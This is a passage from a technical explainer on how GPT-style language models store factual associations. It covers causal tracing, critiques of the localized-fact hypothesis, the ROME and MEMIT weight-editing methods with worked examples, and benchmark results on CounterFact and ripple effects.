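The researchers applied this to 1,000 prompts for which GPT-2 XL named the right object, using ten noise samples for each. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0 per cent in the clean runs and about 8.5 per cent in the corrupted ones, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table gives the main indirect effects, with layers counted from zero.

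| Restored values | Token | Layers | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream state | last of subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | last of subject | centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last of subject | same site | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last of prompt | centred on 32 | about 8.0 |

Strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt are unsurprising, because the model computes its prediction from those states. The discovery was the earlier site, at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single clean state recovers nearly half of the total effect even though the subject's other tokens remain noisy.

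The 8.7-point effect is uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, restoring the state at layer 15 raises the average probability to 15.0 per cent, which would be an effect of 6.5 points. The appendix does not explain the difference.

### Why the windows cover ten layers

The first row of the table comes from restoring a single vector, but the other three come from restoring ten layers at once. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of only one MLP or attention layer, the effect was generally negligible, so they restored outputs from four layers before a chosen layer to five layers after it. The MLP figure of 6.6 points is the effect of restoring the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22 together.

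A large effect from the single state at layer 15 shows that the useful information is present by then, or that later layers can compute it from what is there. It does not show which layer produced the information, because the state includes everything that the embedding and the first 16 layers have added at that token.

Restoring a window of layers together can also make an effect look more concentrated than it is. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored MLPs in GPT-2 XL one at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Joint restoration gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as these sums for windows of three, five and ten layers. The peak for single layers, at layer 15, was fairly weak. Zhang and Nanda suggest that several MLPs may together perform a function that none performs alone, or that restoring a whole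 window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. Either way, the result applies to a range of layers and cannot assign a fact to one of them.

### Severing the MLPs

To test whether the effect at the last subject token depends on later MLPs, Meng and colleagues recorded that token's MLP outputs in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean state as before, but held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values so that the clean state could not affect them.

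With the MLPs severed in this way, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer states apparently contain enough information to identify the subject, but the MLPs must still turn that information into the answer, which they have already done by the higher layers. Severing attention instead did not produce this pattern.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing and severing experiments on GPT-2 XL and 16 other models, using 100 correctly predicted facts. They also severed only the layers where the effects were most concentrated, which reduced the indirect effect in GPT-2 XL by 70 per cent for MLPs and 31 per cent for attention. On this test, attention at the same token contributes, though less than MLPs do. The test may understate attention's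 role, since information blocked in one attention layer can take another route.

### The localized-fact hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the model recalls facts in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. Under this hypothesis, at the last token of "Space Needle", these MLPs receive a vector that identifies the subject and add vectors that represent its properties to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies the accumulated sum to the final token. They also conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well, because earlier work had found that reordering transformer layers has little effect on a model's behaviour.

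The computation at "Space Needle" cannot depend on "is in downtown", because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the MLPs recall properties there, they must do so without information about which property is needed to complete the sentence.

The idea that MLPs store information comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They rewrote an MLP's output as a sum over its neurons. Leaving out constant terms,

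MLP(x) = sum over i of f(x · k_i) v_i

where x is the input vector and f is the nonlinear function. Each neuron i has a key k_i, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to x, and a value v_i, the vector it adds when it does. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 such pairs in each layer. These keys and values are weights of the MLP and have nothing to do with the keys and values in attention.

Geva, Schuster and their co-authors tested this reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. Some lower-layer keys responded to texts ending in a particular word, while upper-layer keys more often responded to a topic, such as television shows. The researchers also multiplied each value by the output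 embedding matrix, much as the logit lens does. In the upper layers, the top token matched the word that followed the key's most activating text up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

This supports the view that MLPs detect patterns and add associated information, but it does not show that an MLP stores facts about named subjects, since "ends with a time range" describes the form of a text, not its subject. Meng and colleagues modified the idea by treating the activity of all the neurons in a layer as one key, so a fact need not be tied to any single neuron.

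### Facts that do not fit

Some prompts depart from the average pattern, and the paper's appendix shows several of them. For a prompt about who developed NTFS, a file system, the decisive MLP activity is at the last letter of the name, as the hypothesis predicts. For a very similar prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive activity is at "Windows", and the information also seems to pass through attention at "Media". When the prompt asks for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the prediction depends on "Mitsubishi" and not on "Electric".

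These two cases suggest a looser rule, in which recall happens once the model has processed enough of a name to determine the answer. "Windows" is enough to suggest Microsoft, but the first letters of NTFS are not.

Other exceptions may not involve recall. When GPT-2 XL gives the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame", and a French title alone makes some answers much more likely than others. In another case, no MLP window within the subject's name is decisive, and the model seems to guess that a person plays the piano because the prompt contains "performing". A correct answer was the only condition for including a prompt among the 1,000, so the averages mix recalled facts with correct guesses.

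### Noise as a way to corrupt the prompt

To check whether their results depended on the type of noise, Meng and colleagues tried also corrupting the token after the subject, matching the noise to the actual distribution of embeddings, and drawing it from a uniform distribution. The pattern held each time, though the effects were smaller. Noise a third as strong as their usual choice barely changed the prediction, leaving too little effect to trace. But all of these checks used noise, and the model never encountered noisy embeddings in training.

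Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping in a similar subject, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". The second prompt is ordinary text, with "Rome" as its answer. They built 145 such pairs from the facts Meng and colleagues used and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, five layers at a time. They found the familiar peak around layer 16 with noise, but no clear peak there with replacement. Across window sizes, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement.

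The gap may arise partly because the two methods remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum still leaves a famous landmark in a European city, so the restored values only have to supply what distinguishes the two. Noise can also destroy the information that the subject is a landmark.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they tested this on the circuit for indirect object identification. On normal sentences, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When they added noise to the second mention of the subject, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, but it recovered all of it when they had replaced the name instead of adding noise. This test used a different task and a smaller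 model than GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results for facts are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

The choice of measure also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda divided the summed effects at the last subject token by the summed effects at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
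|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When the corruption is noise and the metric is logit difference, the middle subject tokens together matter more than the last subject token. In the other three combinations of corruption and metric, the last subject token matters more, most strongly with token replacement. The criticism therefore weakens the claim about middle layers more than the claim about the last subject token.

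### How attention extracts the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied recall without corrupting the prompt. They used about 1,200 correctly completed prompts for GPT-2 XL and a similar number for GPT-J, and prevented the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. Tracing identifies states that can restore an answer, whereas this method identifies when information moves to the final token. They describe three steps:

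1. Early MLPs enrich the last subject token with many related attributes. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the logit lens reads "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" at the end of "Iron Man". Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero reduced the share of related words among the top 50 by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent.
2. Information about the relation moves to the final token. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45 per cent.
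3. In later layers, attention from the final token to the subject extracts the required attribute. Blocking this lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent.

The first step supports the emphasis on MLPs at the last subject token, but shifts their contribution towards earlier layers. The third step conflicts more directly with the 2022 hypothesis. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's output to the final token had the answer as its top word. Just before this, the logit lens ranked the answer only about 1,000th on average at the subject token, so attention was not simply copying a word that was already highly ranked. In 30.2 per cent of these cases, the weights of some attention head linked the subject directly to the answer. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention heads store some factual associations themselves.

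The logit lens can miss information that an attention head can read, so the answer's low rank does not prove that the subject token lacked it in usable form. The heads' weights are stronger evidence against the view that MLPs store all the facts and attention only moves them, though the researchers' method of interpreting those weights is also approximate.

### Re-tests from 2024 to 2026

The original observation is easy to reproduce. *pyvene* (2024), which introduces a software library for interventions, reproduces the main GPT-2 XL traces in about 20 lines of code. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same two sites in four newer models, two of which do not generate text strictly from left to right.

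Alibaba's open Qwen models are a disputed case. Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention at the last subject token had a large effect in these models, and concluded that they recall facts more through attention than through MLPs. Yet in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, severing the most important attention layers reduced the indirect effect by only 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for MLPs. They attribute this to the weakness of the severing test and rely on a further experiment that sets outputs to zero. The 2026 work on diffusion models also found early attention effects in Qwen, but these were secondary to the contribution of the MLPs.

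Traces of single facts are less stable than the averages. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports a peak at layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower peaked at layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, but if a fact had one fixed location, rewording the prompt should not move the peak by several layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) traced two facts about athletes in GPT-2 and found effects in the MLPs in layers 0 to 5. A separate analysis suggested that the link between athlete and sport was already present after the first MLP, so the later layers in the trace may carry the fact rather than retrieve it.

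## Changing one fact with ROME

Causal tracing changes a model's activations for a single run. To test whether middle-layer MLPs store facts in their weights, Meng and colleagues edited the weights directly. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one layer so that the model gives a new answer about one subject, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. They offered ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update models, because it makes only one edit at a time.

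In the original paper's tests, an edited model usually gave the new answer, even when the prompt was reworded, and its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. Researchers have since disputed whether this success shows where GPT models store facts. They have also found that an edited model often fails to apply the new fact in sentences that differ more from the one used for the edit.

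### An output matrix as a store of pairs

ROME builds on the view of an MLP as a key-value store. In GPT-2 XL, the key k is the activity of all 6,400 neurons in one layer's MLP, and the value v is the MLP's output. The output matrix W maps each key to its value, so W stores key-value pairs that satisfy Wk = v.

Suppose the layer already stores many pairs, with their keys as the columns of a matrix K and their values as the columns of V. W usually can't fit them all exactly, so the best it can do is minimize the total squared difference between WK and V. The matrix that does this satisfies

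WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Meng and colleagues assume that training has brought W to this optimum. They then look for a new matrix Ŵ that stores one more pair exactly and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for such problems, give

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from this one removes V, so the method works without knowing what the layer already stores. With C = KKᵀ, the result is

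Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk = v then determines Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the desired output minus the current one, and the denominator is a single number. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. C records how strongly ordinary text activates each neuron and each pair of neurons together. Meng and colleagues estimated it once from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and reused it for every edit. They took the update rule from earlier work on convolutional networks, where it required a numerical search instead of a formula.

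A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, so every key returns itself. Let C have 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means ordinary text uses the first direction more than the second. The edit should make the key k = (1, 1) return v = (3, 1).

- C⁻¹k = (0.5, 1)
- v − Wk = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)
- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5
- Λ = (2, 0) / 1.5 = (1.333, 0)

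Adding Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ to W gives a new matrix with rows (1.667, 1.333) and (0, 1), which maps (1, 1) to exactly (3, 1). The output for the key (1, 0) changes by 0.667 and the output for (0, 1) by 1.333, so the less-used direction changes twice as much. Changing both outputs by 1 would also map k to v, but it would add 2 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 3 to the squared error on the old pairs. ROME's update adds 2 × 0.667² + 1 × 1.333² = 2.67.

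The same formula shows how far an edit spreads. For any other key k′, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

In the example, the key (1, 0.5) receives two thirds of the change, while (1, −0.5) receives none. An edit to the Space Needle therefore also affects another landmark unless their keys are different enough.

### Choosing the key and the value

The key has to represent the subject regardless of the text before it. Meng and colleagues put short random texts in front of the subject's name, recorded the 6,400 numbers at the name's last token, and averaged them across the texts. When they left out the random texts, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Using longer texts or more of them made almost no difference.

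Nobody knows in advance which vector means "is in Paris", so ROME searches for one. It replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z and adjusts z to minimize the sum of two terms:

−log P(Paris | "The Space Needle is in") + λ KL(predictions with z ‖ original predictions)

The first term raises the probability of the new answer, averaged over the random opening texts. The second term, weighted by λ, compares the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" with and without z. It penalizes what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, where editing one property also changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. The search runs for at most 20 steps and doesn't change the model's weights. ROME then inserts the pair with the formula above, which for GPT-2 XL it does in layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effects found by causal tracing.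 The edit takes about two seconds on a professional graphics card.

The penalty matters because the edited layer adds nearly the same vector whether the rest of the sentence is about the tower's city, height or architect. It keeps the model's description of the subject stable when the prompt is the subject followed by "is a", but it does not directly protect the subject's other properties.

### The earlier editors

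Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several existing ways to change a fact.

- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on the new statement until it predicts the new answer. They trained only one layer's MLP output matrix, which they chose by trying the layers in turn.
- **Constrained fine-tuning** does the same but limits how far any single weight can move. In GPT-2 XL the limit was 0.0005.
- **Knowledge Editor (KE)**, which De Cao and colleagues published in 2021, trains a second network to predict a suitable weight change. The second network takes as input the gradient, which shows how small changes to each weight would affect the error on the new fact.
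- **MEND**, by Mitchell and colleagues, also trains a second network. It converts the gradient into a more targeted change to the last few layers.
- **Knowledge neurons**, by Dai and colleagues, looks for a small set of MLP neurons that strongly affect the probability of the old answer. It then adds word embeddings to the output weights of those neurons.

Once trained, KE and MEND make an edit in about a tenth of a second, but the training takes hours to days. ROME needs only an estimate of C, with no such training.

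These methods scored almost the same on specificity in an existing benchmark, zsRE. It tests an edited model on a question, such as the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service, then on a rephrased version and one unrelated fact. ROME produced the edited answer in 99.8 per cent of 10,000 cases. On rephrased questions, it did somewhat worse than versions of KE and MEND trained on this kind of question. On the unrelated facts, every method scored between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent, close to the unedited model's 24.2. Editing a fact about a tank is unlikely to affect a randomly chosen fact, so this test would miss most damage.

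### CounterFact

Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each contain a false statement. One record places the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. False statements make a harder test because the model usually gives them a low probability before the edit, whereas earlier benchmarks often tested changes that already had a high probability.

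Each record has two rephrased prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", usually with some unrelated text in front. It also has about ten prompts on nearby subjects for which the original answer is correct, such as other organizations based in Ankara. These are the subjects most likely to change by accident. The main scores compare only the old and new answers:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edited prompts for which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
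- **Generalization** is the same share for the rephrased prompts.
- **Specificity** is the share of nearby subjects for which the old answer is still more probable.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. For ROME on GPT-2 XL it is

3 / (1/100.0 + 1/96.4 + 1/75.4) = 89.2

The table gives the results for 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J.

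| Model and editor | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| KE | 52.2 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
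| GPT-J, unedited | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 25.5 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 68.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 63.2 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Almost every method could make the model repeat the new fact, but the earlier editors failed on rephrasings, nearby subjects, or both. Training KE and MEND on CounterFact raised their generalization on GPT-2 XL above 95 per cent but lowered their specificity to 6.9 and 5.5 per cent. ROME's specificity was 75.4 per cent, only 2.7 points below that of the unedited model, which already prefers the wrong answer for more than a fifth of the nearby subjects.

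The generalization score is more lenient than it looks, because it counts any rephrased prompt on which the new answer is more probable than the old one, however small the margin. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt, but by only 62.7 on rephrasings. The rephrasings also keep the subject's name unchanged, so they don't test whether the edit works with other names for the subject. This matters because ROME finds the fact by the subject's last token.

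ROME did about as well on smaller models, with overall scores of 87.4 on GPT-2 medium and 88.2 on GPT-2 large.

### Text from an edited model

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and, in another sample, invented the first vaccine. It still gave the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, as astronomy, the same wrong answer as before the edit. The same edit with KE produced text that repeated "medicine" several times in a row, and KE and MEND both also changed Millikan's field to medicine.

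Some ROME edits also changed related outputs to fit the new fact. After an edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed it near Loch Lomond. Other edits changed more than they should have, despite the penalty on essence drift. One that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 led GPT-2 XL to describe the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

In a comparison covering 50 false facts, 15 volunteers judged passages from models edited with ROME against passages from models edited with constrained fine-tuning, the earlier method with the best overall score. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to find it more fluent. On Meng and colleagues' automatic measure of fluency, which detects repetition, the two methods had scored about the same, with 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained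 fine-tuning.

### Do successful edits confirm the location?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for the causal tracing results. They applied ROME at each layer and at several token positions in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalization peaked at the 18th layer, within the range identified by causal tracing.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tests an edit to attention, using constrained fine-tuning of the attention weights in layer 33, where tracing had found strong attention effects. The edited model completed the original prompt by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but when prompted to describe the tower, it generated text calling it a symbol of France. The ROME-edited model generated text calling the tower the symbol of Rome and placing it across from St Peter's Basilica. The paper concludes that the MLPs recall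 the fact and that late attention only helps to choose the next word. But the comparison changes both the component and the editing method, and constrained fine-tuning also generalizes poorly when applied to MLPs.

The evidence from layers relies on averages across facts. Editing success and tracing effects could both peak in the middle layers on average even if, for any particular fact, the layer with the largest tracing effect were no better to edit than other layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

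They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact they ran causal tracing on the MLPs, restoring five layers at a time, and took the largest effect at each layer. They then used ROME to edit the same fact at nine different layers, including layer 6 of 28, its default for this model. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

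rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If tracing shows where to edit, layers with large tracing effects should have high rewrite scores. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero in most other layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score and measured how much of its variance each explained.

| Information used | Variance explained |
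|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 1.6% |
| Layer only | 94.7% |
| Layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to a prediction of whether the edit will succeed. Researchers normally edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9, and edits there succeeded even though many facts had their largest tracing effects in other layers.

The rewrite score is a weak test because ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 per cent of variance explained by the choice of layer may reflect the difference between the last layer and all the others. But Hase and colleagues also found that tracing added little on measures with more room for variation. For rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this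 only to 30.3 per cent. For nearby subjects, the figures were 1.1 and 1.5 per cent.

The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions, and when zero ablation of MLP outputs replaced causal tracing. One possible explanation was that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit affects part of them. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7 to 92.9 per cent.

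### Editing tasks closer to tracing

Causal tracing restores a true fact, while ROME inserts a false one, so the two might involve different layers. To check, Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks on GPT-J: making the true answer less likely, making it more likely, replacing it with whatever the model says when noise is added to the subject, and making the model give the true answer despite the noise. The last task, which they call fact forcing, is the closest to tracing. Besides ROME, they also tested MEMIT, a successor that spreads the change over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five.

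Tracing helped most with fact forcing by fine-tuning, where it raised the explained variance by only 3.2 points, from 63.4 to 66.6 per cent. It added almost nothing for making a true answer less likely, although knowing a fact's location would seem especially useful for that task.

Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with showing that MLP outputs at the last subject token matter, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. But they argue that finding where a representation carries information about a fact is different from finding where a change can alter the output. A change in one layer may override what several others add to the residual stream. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some of them happen to do so.

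This is partly consistent with Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, editing should succeed in many layers, and success at one layer is weak evidence of where the fact was originally stored. Meng and colleagues based the conjecture on a 2021 study of layer order in BERT. Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite claim, that arbitrary reordering badly damages a model.

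The best layer also seems to depend on the method and the measure. When Meng and colleagues tuned the choice of layer for ordinary fine-tuning, they chose layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J, both far from the layers ROME edits. Hase and colleagues found that editing later layers generally did less damage to the model's description of a subject, the opposite of the trend on their other measures.

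### Explanations and further evidence

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a mechanism for Hase and colleagues' finding. It shows that patching activations along a single direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. Such a patch can work by activating a dormant pathway, a direction the model does not normally use for the task but which can still influence its output. A ROME edit could therefore succeed in a matrix that never stored the original fact.

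Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used a different behaviour, truthfulness, to test whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located in a model. They studied Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 7B, and used probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads as likely to control whether its answers are truthful. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads made answers more truthful and worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads. This looked like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

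They then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, the optimized edit worked about as well as training the whole model, but optimized edits at random heads were often just as good. When they edited single heads picked at random, five of the 24 edits matched the result of training the whole model, and the probes had singled out none of those five heads.

This experiment did not involve facts or ROME, so it does not show that ROME would work equally well at any location. But ROME also optimizes its value vector to produce the desired answer. A strong enough search may be able to change the output from many locations, in which case a successful edit would reflect the strength of the search more than where the model stored the information.

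Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, agree that causal tracing and editing results do not match, but reject the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism better may not help people change its behaviour. They argue that the existing understanding is too narrow because it concentrates on MLP weights, and that better editing would require an account of the whole circuit, including attention. Neither paper tests an editor based on such an account, so the disagreement remains open.

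### Does an edit change a fact or a form of words?

Meng and colleagues reported that a ROME edit works in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change the reverse statement, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This is because ROME attaches the new value to a key for "Space Needle", and the model has to complete the reverse prompt before that name appears.

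Niu and colleagues tested this limit by editing GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada. The edit worked, but the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada and "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. The Ottawa answer contradicts the edit, but the Rome answer is a less convincing failure because Rome is still the capital of Italy even if Canada now shares it.

Niu and colleagues also tested synonyms. After an edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and for "odontalgia", the medical term. In a larger test, they changed a person's field of work and asked for the matching occupation, so that if Anaxagoras works in linguistics, the model should call him a linguist. Across three sets of facts, the edits succeeded on the prompts used to make them in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, but scores were much lower for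 both symmetry and synonyms.

In a third experiment, Niu and colleagues edited grammar instead of facts, making GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The change carried over to "The authors near the dancers" but not to sentences about pilots. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of token use, which they do not consider knowledge. The grammar result only weakly supports this, because ROME is designed to limit an edit to one subject. The same restriction counts as specificity when the edit concerns a fact. The failures with synonyms and reversed statements are better evidence, because in those cases the edited model gives contradictory answers about the same thing.

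Edits carry over better to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for the musician Prince. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that they did so in at least 86.8 per cent of cases in every setting. One possible reason is that many aliases are longer or shorter versions of the same name, so their keys may be similar. The test also included only aliases for which the model had given the right answer before the edit.

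### Facts that follow from an edit

Changing one fact usually requires changing others. If Prince has a new brother, that brother also has Prince as a sibling, but Prince's mother stays the same. Cohen and colleagues call these consequences ripple effects. Researchers were still working on them in 2026, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

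To measure them, Cohen and colleagues assembled 2,000 recent true facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. They used hand-written logical rules to derive the test questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows accuracy on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts. The example in the table is an edit that gives Prince a new sibling.

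| What the test checks | Example | ROME | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | the new sibling's own siblings | 26.5% | 39.1% |
| Facts about the new answer | the professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9% | 17.0% |
| Facts reached through another subject | the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label | 37.7% | 13.6% |
| The subject's other properties | Prince's mother | 37.6% | 34.4% |

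The first three rows show that most consequences of an edit do not follow automatically. The example in which Liberty Island gained Loch Lomond as a neighbour was therefore more favourable than a typical ROME edit.

The last row is more worrying because the edit should not have changed any of these answers. The unedited model answered all of these questions correctly, but after a ROME edit it got most of them wrong. CounterFact's specificity score doesn't detect this damage because it tests other subjects, whereas these questions concern other facts about the same subject. ROME's design suggests a cause, since the vector it adds to change one property of a subject is also present when the prompt is about a different property.

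After ROME edited a fact in GPT-J, the model's accuracy on the logical consequences of the edit was 53.8 per cent for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that accuracy is lower for popular subjects because they have many more related facts that an edit ought to change.

When ROME failed to update a related fact, it usually changed the model's answer without correcting it. In a sample of 200 such failures on GPT-2, the model produced a wrong answer or unrelated text in 42 per cent, gave no real answer, such as "unknown", in 31 per cent, and kept its old answer in 27 per cent.

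Some of these failures might occur because the model cannot reason about the new fact. To test this, Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and stated the change in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". Averaged over the three groups of facts, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX-20B and by 29 points on LLaMA 7B. So when the prompt stated the new fact, those models could work out many consequences that they missed when ROME wrote it into their weights. Cohen and colleagues do not give comparable scores for GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, because too few edits passed their filters, so it is less clear how much of these smaller models' failure comes from ROME and how much from limited reasoning.

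## Changing thousands of facts in GPT-J with MEMIT

Applying ROME repeatedly to GPT-J works well for about ten facts, but the results have started to degrade by the 32nd. In October 2022 the ROME team, joined by Arnab Sen Sharma, introduced a successor called MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng et al., 2022). MEMIT writes thousands of facts into a model in one operation. Like ROME, it treats an MLP's output matrix as a store of key-value pairs, but it fits many new pairs together and spreads each change over several layers.

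In the paper's own tests, MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with little visible damage. Later researchers found that the method does much worse when it makes edits one after another, and that the usual tests overstate how often an edited model gives a correct answer.

### Fitting old and new facts together

ROME requires the edited matrix to return one new value exactly. MEMIT drops this requirement and treats the new pairs as extra data to fit alongside the old ones:

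minimize (sum over old pairs of ‖Ŵk − v‖²) + (sum over new pairs of ‖Ŵk − v‖²)

Let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values as columns, and K and V the new ones. As with ROME, the derivation assumes that training has already made W the best fit to the old pairs:

WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ

The edited matrix W + Δ has to satisfy the same condition for both sets together:

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the unknown old values V₀. With C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, and R = V − WK for the gaps between the new values and the current outputs, the solution is

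Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The example used for ROME shows the difference. W is the identity matrix, C₀ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and the key (1, 1) should return (3, 1).

- R = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)
- C₀ + KKᵀ has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2)
- Kᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = (0.2, 0.4)
- Δ has rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0)

MEMIT's edited matrix maps (1, 1) to (2.2, 1), which is 60 per cent of the way to the target of (3, 1). This adds 0.96 to the squared error on the old pairs and leaves a squared error of 0.64 on the new pair, for a total of 1.6. ROME reaches the target exactly but adds 2.67 to the squared error on the old pairs. MEMIT doesn't go further because that would raise the error on the old pairs by more than it would lower the error on the new one.

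How far short it stops depends on a weight, λ. As with ROME, Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ from samples of Wikipedia text, this time scaled by λ:

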